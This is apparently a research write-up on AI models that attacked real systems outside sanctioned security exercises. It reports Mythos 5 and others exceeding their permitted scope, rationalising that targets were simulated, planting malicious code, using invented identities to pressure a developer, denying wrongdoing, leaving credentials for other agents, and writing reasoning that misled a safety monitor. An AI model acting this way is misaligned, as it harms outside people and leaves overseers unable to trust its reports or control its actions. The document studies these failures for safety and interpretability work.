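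The researchers added details to a tool's output that made the internet look more real or more fake, then restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan. With the realistic details, the share of restarts in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When they restarted it from an earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, it acted outside the test environment in 74% to 89% of restarts, and the added details again made no significant difference.

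When the tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original route. In 22% of these restarts, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

At least two explanations fit this pattern. The model might continue unless it is, say, 90% sure that a target is real. Raising its estimate from 5% to 60% would then change what it wrote but not what it did, while a flat statement that the target is real would raise the estimate above 90% and stop the attack. In that case, the model's belief does drive its choice, but it accepts far too much risk. Alternatively, the model may ignore such probabilities and obey a statement that sounds like a boundary. The researchers could test this by telling the model that 30%, 60% or 90% of the hosts on the network were real and checking whether attacks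 became less common as the percentage rose.

The model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. Reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% of the time with one turn in between, and 40% with three. The researchers call this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models they studied in depth.

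When researchers resampled the internal model's actions from the point where it had recognised a real company and backed off, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts. This undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. If each further ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the chances were strongly correlated, as Anthropic accepts they might be, it could have continued indefinitely.

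Even this low rate depended on the evidence, since it fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves. The model always backed off when they wrote that the environment was real, and never did when they wrote that it was a simulation. With neutral text it backed off 14% of the time, so the content of the inserted text explains nearly all of the difference. The belief therefore affected what the model did, at least when it was written as a sentence in the model's reasoning.

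Forbidding access changed Opus 4.7's behavior much more than evidence that the company was real. The researchers inserted various notices and measured how often the model then accessed or attacked the company. It did so in 69% of unmodified restarts and 67% of those with an official record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing. A similar message from the operator reduced it to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 restarts per condition, which is enough to support this comparison.

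| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated view of the systems it attacked | Simulated | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Evidence labelled real: during the run / in isolation | 1% / 79% | 31% / 66% | Not reported |
| Effect of more realistic evidence | No significant change in actions | Backed off in 5.5% of restarts with the real name, 0% with an invented one | No change in actions |
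| What reliably stopped the attack | A flat statement that the host was live | A statement in its own reasoning that the environment was real | A message from the operator forbidding access |

The internal model also seems to have attacked partly because it had no way to quit the task. When the researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of discovering its target was gone. When they instead gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left real systems alone but always looked for simulated ones to attack. Such a model might eventually mistake another real system for a legitimate target.

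### How a tool learns to describe activations

The remaining evidence comes from the activations, mostly through natural language autoencoders. In these, a verbalizer describes an activation in words and a reconstructor is trained to recover the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's starting vector. The reconstructor is a copy of the model with only the layers up to the one under study. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never received a vector from its own middle layers as input. Initial training on Claude's summaries fixes this, and the reconstructions then typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

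In the main training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the ones that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty for changing the verbalizer too much helps keep its text readable.

A false detail in a description can raise the reward if it improves the reconstruction. Suppose an activation of (0.6, 0.8) comes from a passage about a royal dynasty. The description "a passage about the dynasty" might lead the reconstructor to estimate (0.5, 0.6), for a squared error of 0.05. If "a passage about the dynasty's third king" leads it to estimate (0.6, 0.7), the error is only 0.01. Training will favour the second description even if the passage never mentions that king.

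The tools do make mistakes of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a description may give the right dynasty but a made-up king. They also report that claims are more reliable when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text.

The same description also mentioned a rabbit at the line break, and an intervention supported this part. As with the hidden reward, the researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, and steered the model with the difference. When they steered strongly enough, the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested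 that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

The tool also distinguishes between groups of transcripts that should differ. According to Anthropic, it indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, though Claude hardly ever said so. In a trial audit of a model with a hidden motive, auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. The tool is therefore useful for suggesting hypotheses, but auditors who used it still failed in most attempts.

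### Doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down

Anthropic applied this tool and a simpler one, the template lens (T-lens), to the incident transcripts. The T-lens scores how closely a new activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. A high score for "perhaps" suggests that the model is in a state that often precedes "perhaps", even if it writes something else.

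Where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the T-lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps" and "probably", at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The text itself contained no such hedging. The difference might reflect doubt that the environment was simulated, but it could also reflect uncertainty about something else in the same sentences, such as whether the next command would work.

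The natural language autoencoder gave more direct readings. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation, the autoencoder described something as real. The researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text used the word "real" or questioned whether the environment was genuine, so the autoencoder wasn't just repeating those words.

This control leaves two problems. The word "real" in a description can mean "working" rather than "outside the simulation", as it may in a description of a real payment page loading. The tool can also produce false descriptions, and these are more likely to turn up in a long passage. If it wrongly described something as real at one token in 1,000, and the researchers read 200 tokens per action, about 18% of actions would show the signal by accident. Researchers could get a better baseline by running the same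 exercise with an internet that was actually simulated and counting how often the tool described it as real. Anthropic had similarly compared tests with ordinary conversations when it studied suspicion of testing.

The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. They ran the tool five times on each answer and counted a signal only if it appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three runs. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) met this standard. Some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that such a description might only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

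The researchers asked the internal model whether it would proceed if it knew that its target was real. The answer was no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of these the model then continued its task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable signal of rationalisation. Responses in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed none. This comparison group is useful but may have been small. If it consisted of the other 15 of the 225 responses, it would contain no signals about half the time even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

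Anthropic says only that the activations "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state, because one tool can confabulate and the other scores single words that are hard to interpret. The contradictory follow-up answers also suggest a mismatch, which gives the results some support, but Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

The researchers also only read the model's internal states, without changing them. They could have edited "real" to "simulated" in some of the descriptions, used the difference as a steering vector, as in the rhyme experiment, and checked whether the model attacked more often. They could also have added the opposite vector to see whether a stronger internal sign that the systems were real would stop the attack. Without such a test, we don't know whether the unspoken doubt, if it exists, affected the attack. The resampling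 results suggest it may have had little effect, since even the doubts Mythos 5 wrote down did not stop the attack.

### The same situation with newer models

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

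In every harmful run, the model said that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but claimed that the people it encountered were bots or actors. For models that do severe harm only after calling something fake,

P(harm) = P(says it is fake) × P(harm, given that it says so)

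Both factors were lower for the newer models than for Mythos 5. The drop in the first could mean that their reasoning was less biased, and the drop in the second that they were less reckless. These results don't establish that believing the target was fake caused the harm, since a model may decide to act first and then write that the target is fake to justify itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had held back in the honeypots because it suspected a test, whereas the models in these exercises treated a simulation as permission to act.

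The absolute rates are weak evidence about real use, because another AI system ran the simulation and tried to provoke misconduct. A model that called the environment fake was also correct, and if it inferred this from clumsy details, its reasoning may not have been biased.

Mythos 5 looked worse on some tests than on others. On programming tasks that were impossible without leaving a restricted environment, it tried to leave in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, according to Anthropic's own figures, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model on this test too.

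The researchers also had other models continue from points in the original transcripts. Opus 5 never took the next harmful step when continuing Mythos 5's run, but almost always took it when continuing the internal model's run. These tests lasted a single turn and began after another model's mistakes, so they show how a model responds to a bad situation more than how likely it is to get into one.

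### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic next tried to find out where Mythos 5's biased reasoning came from and found no single root cause. It scored models from 1 (best) to 10 on 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was worse than its immediate predecessor, Mythos Preview, at about 2.4, but no worse than earlier generations. Several older models scored between 4.5 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2.

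A classifier flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes early in training and 2.0% near the end. In the most common type, the model recognised that it was breaking an instruction but reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for this. Because the rate didn't rise, Anthropic infers that its training environments don't directly encourage biased reasoning. That is reasonable for these mild forms, but training could make them rarer while strengthening a more general habit of finding excuses.

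One type resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. These episodes came mainly from tasks with faults that made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that the websites were fake, and Anthropic suggests that extensive exposure to simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one without these episodes, and checking whether that copy is less biased towards assuming a simulation when the evidence is ambiguous.

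The clearest experimental evidence comes from training that might have prevented the problem, in environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and one without. It released the version without them because its employees found it much more usable, and because early evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake. Researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and trained it with a broader set of these environments. Its average bias score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

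The difference is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the training changed the model. The model may have learned to assess evidence more fairly, or it may have learned to give up sooner when stuck, and so would have less to rationalise. The internal model's use of a command to end the task suggests that the second effect could be substantial.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks.

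### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A separate incident further tests the simulation account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 attempts at security exercises with seven models between July 25 and 28, 2026. This time the internet access was deliberate. AISI says it had also disabled the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' underlying abilities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a developer to accept it. The developer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

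Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in early August the institute still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The reasoning the institute later published shows that the model partly worked this out. Mythos 5 wrote that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real", but it still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. So it could accept that a system was real while keeping the part of the story that allowed it to continue, as it did in 24% of its harmful runs in Anthropic's simulation.

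The institute and Anthropic published fuller analyses on October 23. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found Mythos 5 continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged that continuing could cause harm. In the earlier incident, a plain statement that the host was live had stopped the original attack. The difference may come from the wording or from how far the attack had progressed, but plain information about what is real doesn't reliably stop this model.

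Anthropic replayed the run from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of cases, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. All four models started from the same transcript, so something about Mythos 5, not just the misleading situation, made it much more likely to attack.

Unlike the models in Anthropic's own incidents, the agent in this run also tried to hide what it did. When a GitHub user reported the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and claimed to have fixed an accident. iTnews adds that in another run, a Mythos 5 agent left login details and instructions for other agents taking the same test. Denying an attack to an outsider is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that everyone involved is part of a game, though the agent could have been playing an attacker within that game.

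### Reading models that write less

These investigations have influenced what Anthropic's interpretability researchers work on. For years they mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

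One reason for the change is that investigators increasingly need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context drove the decision. Another is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

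If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is less reassuring, because the model has less need to write down a harmful plan to carry it out. This ability doesn't mean that the model will hide its reasons for an action.

Mythos 5 posed a different problem because it wrote a lot of reasoning, and that reasoning was misleading. Anthropic tested this using a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results.

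Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input would not work in every case. The monitor caught the internal model only because that model had noticed and described the harm it was doing. It also caught Opus 4.7 with the reasoning included. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have flagged all three incidents, though Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms this would cause.

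A monitor that reads activations would need to improve on this simple method. Natural language autoencoders need too much compute for this, since they write hundreds of tokens about every activation they read. Classifiers that need less compute already detect hacking, and those that Anthropic tested flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. But they also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when the exercise required hacking. To distinguish the attack from the exercise, a monitor would have to detect that the model recognises its target as real or off limits, and so far there is only weak evidence that anyone can read this from activations.
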